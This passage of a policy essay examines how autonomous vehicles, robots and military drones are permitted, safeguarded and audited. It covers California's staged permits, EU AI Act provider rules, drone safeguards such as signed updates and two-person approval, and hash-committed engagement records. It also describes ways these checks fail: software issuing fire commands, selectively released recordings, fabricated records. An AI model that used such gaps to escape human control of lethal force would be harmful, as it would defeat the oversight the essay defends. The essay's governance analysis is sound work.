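| Driverless testing | Remote staff | 10,000 miles of testing with a driver, data on failures and collisions, notice to local authorities and a plan for emergency services |
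| Deployment | Remote staff | 10,000 miles of driverless testing, a new safety case and a crash data recorder |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The mileages in the table are for low-speed vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), other light vehicles need 50,000 miles at each phase and heavy ones 500,000.

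The second stage requires a test driver to be physically in the driver's seat. A remote driver doesn't qualify, so a company that had removed the driver has to put one back. If its vans have no room for a person, it will need a version with room for one. Miles driven remotely don't count towards the next permit, even if recordings of them trained the software, because the software wasn't driving.

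The mileage requirement is easy to meet. Twenty vans each driving 50 miles a day cover 10,000 miles in ten days. If they have no serious collisions, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 3,300 miles, at 95% confidence. Even 50,000 miles without one would only lower that limit to about one every 16,700 miles. The requirement will exclude software that fails often, but the safety case has to show that serious collisions are rare enough.

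The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to report every "disengagement", which included occasions when a test driver had to take over for safety. They now report system failures, hard braking and vehicles stranded in traffic. Disengagement counts were easy to misread, but the new reports also have gaps. A test driver who takes over because the software misjudged a cyclist may not be responding to a "malfunction". Companies report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour, so they would seldom have to report it for the 25-mile-an-hour vans.

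#### Remote staff

California distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote driver does some or all of the driving, such as braking or steering, in real time. A remote assistant gives the software information or a new goal, such as a way around a blocked lane, but the software still does the driving. Remote drivers need a state permit, three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean record and training for each kind of task. Assistants need a licence and training but no state permit.

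The definitions depend on what staff do, even though calling everyone an assistant might save the company money. Both kinds of staff must be able to stop the van and keep it stopped. The company must also describe the communication link's delays and what the van does if the link fails.

#### Changes and withdrawal

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with a deployment permit needs approval before it changes the level of automation, area, type of road or operating hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The speed increase is measured from the approved permit, so gradual increases count too. Retraining the driving model is not on the list, so a new model could drive quite differently on the same streets without an amended permit.

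The DMV can shrink a fleet, limit its area or hours, or require a person on board. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if a company misrepresents safety information or makes an unapproved conversion by deploying vehicles with undisclosed autonomous functions.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has only recently been able to impose penalties smaller than suspending or revoking a permit. It lacked that power in August 2023, after Cruise robotaxis had blocked emergency responders, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused its video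 of the crash before the dragging.

### The EU AI Act: who becomes the provider?

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, whoever the user is. If an army uses a van company's self-driving software only to move ammunition, the Act doesn't apply to that use. If the company sells the same product to armies and supermarkets, the Act still covers the civil use. It also covers military software if someone starts using it to deliver parcels.

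Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In *ARC*, a proposal for governing robots, Eide and Holt (2026) point out that working near people doesn't by itself make a robot high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must, among other things, manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and monitor it after sale.

The EU AI Act leaves most high-risk requirements for aircraft and road vehicles to their own safety laws, so a gas company is a better example. If the company buys software that marks suspected cracks for an inspector to check, then connects it to valves that shut off the supply without anyone confirming the crack, the software has probably become a safety component in the gas supply, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes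 its provider. The gas company would take on the provider's duties once they apply, even if it wrote none of the detection software.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system also becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check against the Act's requirements, and if it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

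A provider that planned from the start to remove the human supervisor could therefore do so later without the change counting as a substantial modification. That's reasonable if the first assessment examined the unsupervised version. An auditor should check that the assessment examined this version rather than just mentioning it.

The original provider normally has to give the new provider the information it needs, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A buyer who converts the system anyway may then be responsible for an assessment without having the documents to complete it.

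| | EU drone rules | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The flight no longer fits the open category or the existing authorisation | Installing a system meant to do all the driving, or later making a listed change | Substantial modification, or a new purpose that makes the system high-risk |
| Who must act | The drone's operator applies | Whoever installed the system applies | The new provider arranges an assessment and registers the system where required |
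| Evidence | Risk assessment | Miles, failure data and a safety case | Conformity assessment and technical documentation |
| Withdrawal | The authority limits, suspends or revokes the authorisation | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit | Authorities order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system |

### The ARC proposal

Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC) is a proposal that Eide and Holt published as a preprint in September 2026, before peer review. No regulator has adopted it as a standard, and two of its three layers are drafts from Eide and Holt's own company, Wybe Labs.

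According to one three-layer proposal, people confuse what a robot can do with what it may do. The first layer tests the AI model's response to physical dangers. In the second, an independent body tests the complete robot. In the third, the site's operator and a named person authorise one robot to do one class of task at one site. A robot with an excellent record in a warehouse would need a separate authorisation to carry meals in a care home.

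The proposed autonomy levels run from A0, for remote operation, to A5, which no robot can currently attain because the proposal sets out no way to qualify. The highest level a robot can reach also depends on how it learns. Robots that change only through tested releases can reach A4, while those that learn from a whole fleet can't go beyond A2, supervised operation, unless each site controls the updates. These learning-based limits would fill the gap that California's rules leave for retrained models.

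Under Eide and Holt's thresholds, a care-home robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, to move from supervised operation to A3. That allows one intervention in the minimum period. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs help twice as often as the limit would still pass about 41% of the time. It would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention to show with 95% confidence that a robot meets the limit. Eide and Holt say they haven't validated their thresholds, and this one looks too weak to protect vulnerable people.

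A better approach is to let permission last only as long as the evidence supports it. If a robot stops meeting its conditions, its authorisation is suspended and it automatically drops one autonomy level. For this to work, the site must keep enough trained people to take the work back, because a company that has dismissed its remote drivers can't return to remote driving the next day.

### Could armed forces use staged permits?

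An army could copy much of the civil permit system. It could let software mark targets for a pilot before letting the software aim, and tie each permission to one kind of target in one area. Lawyers could attach conditions from their weapons reviews to each stage. The parts that depend on stable conditions and on outsiders would be harder to reproduce.

California companies must tell local authorities which roads they will test on and when. An army can't publish such plans, but it could show them to inspectors with security clearance. Reports from bystanders are harder to replace. Before the new reporting rules, the DMV knew about stranded vehicles only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. Few people near a front line can report a drone that behaves strangely, and an army may not believe those who do.

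Wartime urgency is a stronger reason to shorten reviews than to skip staged testing. The van company could drive its test miles in ten days, but the DMV has 30 business days to decide whether a deployment application is even complete. An army under attack may not be able to wait six weeks, so it could instead grant temporary permission for a few drones in a small area, with an expiry date that nobody in the unit can extend.

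An enemy who keeps changing the conditions is a more serious problem. In 2023 activists immobilised autonomous vehicles by putting traffic cones on their hoods. An enemy will try much harder, and a drone's good record may be a poor guide to its performance two months later. California's deployment permits last until the DMV withdraws them or the company gives them up, which would be far too long for a weapon.

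ARC's lapsing permissions would suit a war better, but they depend on a steady supply of data, and a drone that has lost its link can't send any. The army would have to keep testing the software against the latest countermeasures and withdraw permission if it hadn't been tested recently.

The absence of an outside regulator is probably the hardest problem. The DMV could take away Cruise's permit because the agency didn't answer to Cruise's managers. In a defence ministry, the official who grants permission and the commander who wants the weapon usually answer to the same minister. A parliamentary committee or audit office with cleared staff could provide some independence, but only if it could get the full recordings. If a unit chose which clips to hand over, it could mislead the reviewers as Cruise allegedly misled the DMV.

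Without such a body, a military permit would mostly record the army's own decision. That record would still be useful because it would show who agreed to remove the operator and what evidence they had at the time.

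## Measures that prevent or slow an unapproved conversion

A permit is easier to enforce if nobody can exceed it without new hardware, a new signature or a second person's consent. The buyer of a piloted system can ask the supplier for such barriers during design, at delivery and while the system is in use. Some barriers already exist, while others are only guidance or proposals.

| Stage | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
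|---|---|---|
| Design | Flight control separate from weapon release | US guidance, not binding |
| Design | Release only on a live human command | Partly in US guidance, which also accepts consent given in advance |
| Design | Defined lost-link behaviour | Normal in civil drones, US guidance for military ones |
| Delivery | Signed inventory of software and models | Established for ordinary software, newer for trained models |
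| Delivery | Signed updates and attestation | Everyday technology on phones and many computers, but a drone buyer has to ask for it |
| Use | Limits on recording and retention | Common for privacy, a proposal as a barrier to conversion |
| Use | Approval by two authorities | In use for some weapons, a proposal as a technical lock on a function |
| Use | Staged release | In use for Californian vehicles, mostly a proposal for weapons |

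### Separating flight from weapon release

If one computer both flies a drone and releases its weapon, a software update may be enough to convert it. One safeguard is to separate the two functions so that the flight software has no route to the release circuit. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends running safety-related software separately from other software. In one of its examples, a ground vehicle's stability checks run on a different processor from its autonomous navigation.

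SAE's *Considerations for Safe Store Operation on Manned and Unmanned Vehicles* (2017) draws on years of experience with weapons on crewed aircraft to advise designers of armed uncrewed ones. It recommends cutting a weapon's release circuit off from the vehicle's power until someone intends to fire. The circuit should then need one message to arm and another to fire, in that order. Each message should come from a separate action by the controller, and at least one should originate off the vehicle.

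With this design, new navigation software can change where the drone goes but can't make it fire. Anyone who also wants the software to control firing has to alter the release circuit, which takes a workshop and leaves a trace that an inspector can look for. The design requires an extra processor, more wiring and more testing. The added expense is minor on a large aircraft but could be a noticeable share of the price of a small drone.

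Separating steering from weapon control protects much less when the drone is itself the weapon. The Bumblebee and the Molniya attack by flying into their targets, so the software that steers them also delivers the warhead. A designer can still separate steering from arming, but once the drone is armed, whoever or whatever steers it determines what it hits.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories in which AI plans the experiments, uses a similar separation, with a safety layer between the planner and the equipment. When the planner requests a command u_AI, the safety layer chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖² within fixed limits. For example, if the planner requests 90°C and the limit is 80°C, the heater goes to 80°C. A request within the limits passes through unchanged.

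A drone could have a similar layer to enforce a height limit, a speed limit or a boundary on a map. But this works only for limits that engineers can write as formulas and check with sensors. No comparable formula exists for whether a person in a camera image is a civilian, so a safety layer can confine a weapon to an area without making its targeting there lawful.

The manufacturer could drop the separation from its next model, and an owner's engineers could rewire the model they already have. An American programme may depart from the guidance if it records its reasons and the responsible official accepts the added risk. A buyer should therefore write the separation into the contract rather than rely on a general airworthiness certificate. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority points out that NATO's airworthiness code for drones does not cover weapon release, unpredictable flight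 or the security of the command link.

### Requiring a command from a live operator

The two messages don't necessarily reflect a person's decision, because in the US guide the "control entity" that sends them can be a human or authorised software. The guide also allows firing with the software's consent under criteria an operator set beforehand, and one of its examples treats the launch itself as authorisation to fire. A drone could follow this advice and still attack something its operator never saw.

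Even so, the 2021 guide is stricter than the 2007 edition. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the earlier edition let autonomous systems take over any function and did not ensure a human role at any level. The 2021 edition says that AI should not control the firing function and that a human should always be able to take back authority.

A buyer who wants a person to decide on each attack as it happens should specify that an operator must send a separate fire command for each one after seeing the target, and that the command expires if the drone doesn't act on it promptly. This prevents a conversion that only removes the operator from the procedure, because the drone still can't fire without the command. The requirement takes staff time and a working link. Anyone who controls the ground station could bypass it by having software send the command,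 so the station needs as much protection as the drone.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes a subtler failure in which oversight rules become prompts on a screen, and operators keep formal responsibility but lose any practical chance to disagree. An operator who gets a prompt every four seconds will satisfy the release circuit while exercising little judgment.

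### Deciding what happens when the link fails

A drone needs instructions for losing contact with its operator. Without them, what it does next may depend on its last command. The US guide gives the examples of a ground vehicle that keeps rolling down a slope and an aircraft that continues out of range because nobody programmed a return point.

A specification should state how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link, what the machine then does, and what happens to orders already in progress. In one example from the guide, an aircraft with live weapons loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. It turns for home as instructed, and then the link comes back. If the old order is still valid, the aircraft may fire even though the scene has changed. The guide therefore suggests limiting how long undelivered messages stay valid.

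"Enters a safe state" is too vague for a contract. The guide describes a safe state as one with acceptable risk in the current mode of operation, so a system with its weapons armed can be in a safe state during an attack. The buyer should instead name the action, such as "disarms and flies to the recovery point".

The rule described earlier, against choosing new targets after losing contact, prevents jamming or a dropped connection from turning a piloted weapon into an autonomous one. It comes from the 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not repeat it, although the senior review would cover most weapons that switch to an autonomous mode when the link fails. The 2021 guide recommends the older restriction and adds that an operator's earlier approval of a target should expire after a set time.

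The main objection is that a weapon that stops when jammed is of little use in a war where both sides jam constantly. An army that accepts such a weapon gives its enemy a cheap way to switch it off. But stopping is only one of the possible responses:

- **Continue against a target that a human has already chosen.** This keeps most of the military value, as the Bumblebee's attack on the warehouse suggests. If the drone loses that target, it abandons the attack.
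- **Return.** This saves the drone, but needs enough battery and navigation that works without the link. The crew may also have to approach an armed drone, so it must make its weapon safe and show that it has done so.
- **Self-neutralise.** The drone disarms or destroys itself. The army loses the drone, and the method must not endanger people below or leave unexploded explosives behind.

The option of continuing is much safer if the authorisation has an expiry time. In the earlier example, a two-minute authorisation covers the 100-second approach but rules out circling for half an hour while people move in and out of the area.

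The army gives up the ability to attack anything that no one had seen before the link failed, which is a real loss, particularly against moving targets deep inside a jammed area. But an army that wants this ability should seek approval for an autonomous weapon rather than obtain one through a lost-link setting. The engineers who maintain that setting can usually change it, so it should be one of the functions that require separate approval.

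### Listing what the buyer receives

At delivery, the supplier should hand over an inventory of every program and trained model on the drone and at the control station. Each entry should have a version number and a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone changes the file. The supplier signs the inventory so that any later alteration to it can be detected.

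The inventory gives lawyers and inspectors a fixed version to compare with later ones. It takes little work to produce if the supplier already keeps good records, although someone has to update it with every release. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss found in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* that buyers outside closely integrated sectors such as defence often don't get the information they need from vendors to manage autonomy risks. A police force or inspection company should therefore ask for the inventory before it pays.

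A fingerprint identifies a file but not what the software does, so the list should also name each function the software can perform, including any that the supplier has switched off, together with the task and conditions it was built for. Sheh and colleagues point out that a claim like "Level 5 autonomy" means little without a stated task and environment. A dishonest supplier could still leave something out, so there is good reason to make the signed list a warranty that the buyer can enforce.

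Add-on equipment also needs to be recorded. The US guide warns that a kit fitted to an existing vehicle may not detect some of that vehicle's faults. A conversion can also disable a safeguard by accident. In the guide's example, removing a drone's remote-control function also removes the checks on all its incoming messages, and a corrupted message later crashes the software.

### Signed updates and attestation

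The supplier signs each update by using a secret key to calculate a signature. The drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before installing an update, the drone checks that the signature came from the supplier's key and that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. It refuses any update that fails either check.

Requiring signed updates blocks software from strangers and accidental installation of the wrong file. It does not stop a supplier that holds the only signing key from sending an unwelcome update that converts the whole fleet. A concerned buyer could require two signatures, one from the supplier and one of its own, on any update that affects a named function.

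Signature checks take very little time, but the signing keys need careful management. If the supplier closes and its key is lost, the buyer may be unable to fix a dangerous fault, so the contract should specify who gets the key. The 2023 US directive calls for anti-tamper protection and cybersecurity, but it also requires tests showing that developers can reprogram AI-enabled weapons quickly. Signing is compatible with both. Most of the delay in an urgent update comes from deciding whether to sign it, and a buyer can shorten that delay with temporary signatures that expire after, say, two weeks.

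Signatures control what gets installed on a drone, and attestation lets an inspector check later what is running. As the drone starts, a protected chip records the fingerprint of each program that loads. The inspector sends the drone a new random number, and the chip returns the fingerprints and that number, signed with a key that stays inside the chip. The random number shows that the chip produced the report in response to this request. The inspector then compares the fingerprints with the inventory.

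An official could check all 200 pipeline drones from the previous example this way without visiting the hangar, if the drones were connected. She would also have to check the control stations. The buyer pays for suitable chips and the engineering to use them.

Both technologies establish which software runs, but not whether its behaviour is lawful. A target-recognition model with a valid signature may still confuse tractors with trucks, and the same model may be lawful to use in an empty desert but unlawful in a town. Neither technology would reveal a commander's decision to stop reviewing targets if the software stayed the same.

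An owner with full control of the hardware may be able to replace the protected parts or the entire computer. Signing and attestation therefore protect well against outsiders, careless units and a supplier acting without permission, but only weakly against a government that has decided to convert its own drones. Even then, attestation can help inspectors, because a drone that stops sending valid reports gives them a specific reason to visit.

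### Recording less and keeping it for less time

A company that keeps fewer recordings has less material for training a system to replace the operator. The data clauses discussed earlier restrict what a supplier may do with recordings, while technical limits reduce what is recorded or kept. A system might save video only around faults and collisions, store it without the operator's commands, or overwrite it after 30 days.

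If it deleted recordings after 30 days, the invented delivery company that collected 240,000 corrections a year would hold only about 20,000 at any time. That would slow a company that decided to build a driving model from old records. It would hardly affect a company that updates its model every month, because deleting recordings doesn't undo earlier training, so short retention needs to be combined with a ban on training.

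Buyers should also distinguish between switching off learning and switching off recording. Under the US guide, a system shouldn't act on newly learned behaviour that affects safety until someone has validated it, and the operator should be able to disable learning. But the system may keep collecting data in the meantime. One of the guide's examples is a camera system on a crewed vehicle that gathers data to help a future uncrewed vehicle detect pedestrians. This is a sensible way to build a safer robot, but a buyer worried about conversion would want to know about it.

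Short retention periods have a considerable drawback, because engineers need recordings to find faults and investigators need them after an accident. The buyer therefore still needs the restricted copy recommended earlier. Whoever administers the storage can also lengthen the retention period, often by changing a single setting. Longo argues that limits on what a system may be used for should be built into its architecture from the start, because data and algorithms move between civil and military use, but this is still a proposal.

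### Making two authorities agree

One measure keeps a function off until two people from separate organisations approve it. One might be responsible for the mission and the other for safety or law. This requirement stops a commander, engineer or salesperson from converting a system alone.

Under the UK government's *Air Launched Weapon Release*, the team responsible for a weapon already has to authorise its carriage and release from an aircraft, and a separate airworthiness authority has to accept it. The rule covers physical and flight safety, but the same arrangement would be easy to apply to autonomy. The senior review under the US directive is a similar check. The directive also makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that no one modifies a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories without approval, which covers conversions in the field.

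A buyer could also enforce the agreement through the machine's software, which would accept the new function only with both authorities' signatures. For most drones this is only a proposal, though it needs nothing beyond the signed updates described above.

A second approver helps only if she makes her own judgement. Suppose each approver would catch 80% of bad releases. Working independently, they would together catch 96%, but if the second signs whatever the first has signed, they would still catch only 80% and the second approval would just add delay. Giving the second approver her own technical staff is expensive, but without them she may have to trust the project's engineers.

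A superior can also waive the requirement, as US policy allows in urgent cases. Policy can change too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisages a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

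Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that President Trump issued a memorandum in June to speed up military adoption of AI. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so a replacement for the 2023 directive may already exist.

### Releasing a function in stages

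A staged release expands what a function is allowed to do only after it meets criteria set before the tests. This prevents a good demonstration from leading directly to general permission.

Suppose the tank-inspection company wants its drone to fly routes with nobody watching. It will accept a failure rate of up to 1%, and it counts a flight as a failure if the drone touches a tank, leaves the permitted area or needs the supervisor to take over. The drone then completes 300 supervised flights without a failure.

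If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 300 flights without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The company can therefore treat 1% as an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. For any series without failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound.

This doesn't show that the drone is safe enough. With 2,000 flights a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 failures a year. The company might accept that if a typical failure only scratches a propeller guard, but not if the tanks hold petrol. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 flights without a failure. At ten a day, that is 300 days of testing instead of 30.

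The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested, and it assumes that one flight's result doesn't affect the next. If 290 of the flights took place in dry weather and ten in rain, the wet flights could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 26% in rain. It would be reasonable to release the function in dry weather at tanks where a collision would do little damage, and to keep the supervisor in all other cases.

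The approvers need to see every series of tests, including the unsuccessful ones, because a drone that fails on 1% of flights has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean series of 300 flights in ten attempts. The criterion can also reject good software, since a drone with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail at least once in 300 flights about a quarter of the time. If the company retrains the model, the old flights no longer count in full, because they tested different software.

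The same arithmetic applies to weapons, but they are harder to test. In Ukraine's September trial of guidance modules, each company had three attempts. Even with three hits, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 63%. An army could run far more trials on recorded video, but it would still need flights against realistic jamming and decoys.

The people who set the criteria can loosen them under pressure, so the second approver should have a copy from before testing began. Each stage also needs a maximum number of machines and an end date. The US directive requires the final senior approval only before fielding, and its definition of "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. If a stage had no such limits, a weapon could stay in an "experiment" for years without that approval while units came to depend on it.

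## Auditing whether a human still makes the decision

Most of these safeguards depend on being able to check later whether a person is still making the decision. This is hard from the outside, because a drone that picks its own targets can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead as one whose pilot picks each target, and can fly the same path to the same target.

The only difference between a remotely piloted weapon and an autonomous one may be software, which the owner can change after the inspector leaves. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting a partly automated weapon to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. Altmann (2024), in *Verification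 Is Possible*, still considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously. He notes that a US national security commission went further, calling arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

His solution is to check after an attack whether a person controlled it. This makes the problem manageable, but an army could keep a target-selection mode switched off for years and pass every check. But on the UN chair's reading of "is capable of", its weapon would be autonomous from the day the army installed the mode. The treaty that Gubrud and Altmann want would ban possession as well as use, so checks on past attacks would enforce only part of it.

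### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What an auditor can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether the drone has a receiver, a weapon mount or a computer that could run recognition software | What the software does, and what the owner installs afterwards |
| Radio emissions | Whether the drone was in contact with anyone during the flight | Whether the person at the other end decided anything |
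| Software examination | Which functions the drone had on the day of the examination | Which of them it used in a particular attack |
| Engagement records | Who was at the controls, what they saw and what they ordered | Attacks that nobody recorded, and records that someone staged |

Physical inspection would work well for a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But around 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up. If piloted weapons stay legal, inspectors have to look for subtler signs of autonomy, such as the type of computer chip.

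Experts differ on how much a drone's chips can show about whether it is autonomous. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that a specialised AI chip does not prove autonomy, since it may only help a human operator, but that its absence is strong evidence against autonomy. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, cautions that ordinary processors can also run AI and may be enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt's caution matters more here because many of the drones that armies convert are small. The absence of a specialised chip is better evidence against autonomy in a large, fast aircraft, which has to process a lot of data quickly.

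Radio evidence also doesn't reliably show whether a human is making the decision. A drone that emits no radio signal may be choosing its own target, but it may also be flying to preset coordinates, taking commands from a pilot through a fibre-optic cable, or finishing an attack on a truck that its pilot locked on to before losing the link. Even if a drone transmits video until impact, nobody may be watching it.

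Kallenborn also suggests watching how drones behave. If a drone turns towards a vehicle a twentieth of a second after the vehicle comes into view, no person ordered the turn. Hundreds of drones attacking together are unlikely to have an operator each, although they could all be following preset routes. If they also adapt to unexpected events, that is stronger evidence of autonomy. Even then, an observer knows only that software was steering, and a person may still have chosen the target.

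An inspector can learn more by examining the software, but armies guard their code closely, and she may not be able to interpret a trained model even with full access to it. Mittelsteadt proposes that she examine only the subsystems that control the use of force, which he calls "verification zones", and assume that any closed part of the system might contain AI. She then traces where the weapon's instructions come from. She cannot rule out AI control if a closed part can send the instruction to fire, but she can rule it out if every instruction has to pass through a short, readable program that accepts "fire" only from a human source. That program could still accept target coordinates from navigation software.

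Mittelsteadt concedes that few existing systems divide so neatly. The method is also harder to apply to drones that attack by crashing into the target, because the inspector would need to see the steering software, which may be what the manufacturer most wants to hide. The inspector also has to examine the control station.

The inspector can detect later changes to the code by keeping its digital fingerprint and comparing it on return visits, or by using attestation to check remotely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes also registering the state of the trained model and tying the weapon's legal review to it, so that an unauthorised learning update could void the army's permission. Mittelsteadt suggests monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that a computer gives off when it runs code, since an unusual pattern could indicate tampering, but an army at war probably would not let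 foreign inspectors attach such a sensor to its drones.

### What wreckage can establish

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Neither statement establishes what happened, but physical evidence from the drone might have helped, since investigators can sometimes recover flight logs, images and video from wreckage and trace its components.

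If the wreckage has no receiver and no sign of a fibre-optic cable, it is very likely that nobody was piloting the drone when it hit. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Ukrainian investigators treated missing control antennas, together with the onboard computers, as "one indication" of autonomous operation, which is about the right weight to give this evidence.

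Investigators may also find a list of the objects the software can recognise, as Ukrainian officials say they did after the Zaporizhzhia strike. Such a list is good evidence of what the software could detect. But terminal guidance can use the same categories to help a pilot lock on, so investigators also need to know what the program does after it detects something. The computer itself is weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have found the same Nvidia module in four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile, and the module can be used for navigation as well as targeting.

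Wreckage is least helpful for showing whether a human made the decision when the drone could operate in more than one mode. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, describes a drone with a camera, an artificial-vision module and a radio modem through which operators could steer it from up to 150 km away. The wreckage would contain the same parts whether an operator had flown it all the way, handed over to the software near the target, or left everything to the software after launch.

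To tell which mode the drone used, investigators would need a surviving log of mode changes or a recording of its radio traffic. Encryption can keep them from reading the log, and Kallenborn notes that sophisticated military drones may destroy themselves to prevent examination. The people who hold the wreckage are usually at war with the drone's owner. They should let outside experts copy the memory before anyone else works on it, or the owner can claim that its enemy planted the evidence.

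### Gubrud and Altmann's engagement records

The owner of a weapon can collect much better evidence than its enemy can. In the 2013 proposal, each attack by a remotely operated weapon would produce a record with:

- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a second video of the console and the operator's hands on the controls
- the commands that the console received
- codes that identify the accountable operator and commander, perhaps stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.

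The state would keep the record. A device at the console would calculate a short code from it and store the code with the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone could know how its hardware and software work. A second glass box on the weapon would store the time the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot to have caused it. The console would also send its code to the weapon straight after the attack to show that the two were in contact.

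Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to check the glass boxes and copy the codes. If someone later had good reason to suspect that a weapon had attacked autonomously, the organisation would ask the state for the record of that attack.

The proposal also requires the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or on preprocessed data, and to hold fire otherwise. The operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to attack it. The rule on preprocessed data is too strict to apply literally, because every digital camera processes what it records. But requiring the commander to see something other than the software's conclusion is sensible.

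The scheme works better for large drones that return to base than for the small ones common in Ukraine, which destroy themselves and any glass box on board. For such weapons, Altmann suggests sending the drone's data to the control station just before the attack, though he says the rules for these weapons still need work. Jamming would often cut off the transmitted record at lock-on. An auditor could then confirm that the operator chose a truck, but not that the software stayed with that truck after the link failed. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, machines transfer their records when they reconnect, which a drone that has exploded cannot do.

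Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. This argument is convincing for an aircraft that costs millions, but less so for a crew that launches cheap drones from a different cellar every night and would have to carry a sealed box and a second camera.

### How a commitment works

The short code is a cryptographic commitment, which ties the state to one version of the record without revealing what is in it. A hash function calculates the code, as it does the digital fingerprints described earlier. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function called SHA-256 turns the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters.

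Suppose an operator attacks a truck on 3 March:

1. The console saves the record, perhaps two gigabytes of video and commands, and adds a long random number.
2. The glass box runs the record and the random number through SHA-256 and gets 64 characters.
3. The treaty organisation receives the 64 characters. The state keeps the record and the random number to itself.
4. In November, someone alleges that no person chose the truck, and the organisation asks for the record.
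5. The state hands over the record and the random number.
6. An inspector runs them through SHA-256 and compares the result with the code from March.

If the codes match, the state has produced the record it committed to in March. If it had altered even one frame since then, the codes would differ. No one knows a practical way to recover the record from its code, or to make a different record with the same code. SHA-256 can produce about 10⁷⁷ different codes, too many to search by trial and error.

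The random number, a standard addition that isn't in the 2013 paper, protects short or predictable records. Without it, an enemy who suspected that a record contained only "operator 7, target approved" could hash those words and see whether the codes matched.

A single code covers the whole record, so the state has to disclose the whole record to prove any part of it. Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal only selected details. The console could allow this by making separate codes for the video, the commands and the identities. The state could then disclose the commands and keep the video secret.

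If each attack has a separate code, the deletion of an entry from the state's log might go unnoticed. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI software, links the entries by including in each one a commitment to those before it. If someone deletes entry 412, entry 413 no longer matches, but the chain can't reveal an attack that nobody entered.

A matching code doesn't show that the record was honest to begin with. Eide and Holt make the same point about robot safety certificates. A hash can prove that a certificate existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the assessor was competent.

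### Secrecy, false records and sudden withdrawal

States worry that records of their attacks will help their enemies. Altmann proposes delaying disclosure by months, though probably not by much more than a year. In a war as long as the one in Ukraine, a year-old recording could still show an enemy how a unit works, so some states would want a longer delay.

Anyone who stole the treaty organisation's database could tell how often a state attacked and when from the times stored with the codes. Gubrud and Altmann also say that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the codes. The state could hide the times inside the records and submit its codes in weekly batches, but it would then have up to a week to fabricate a record before committing to it.

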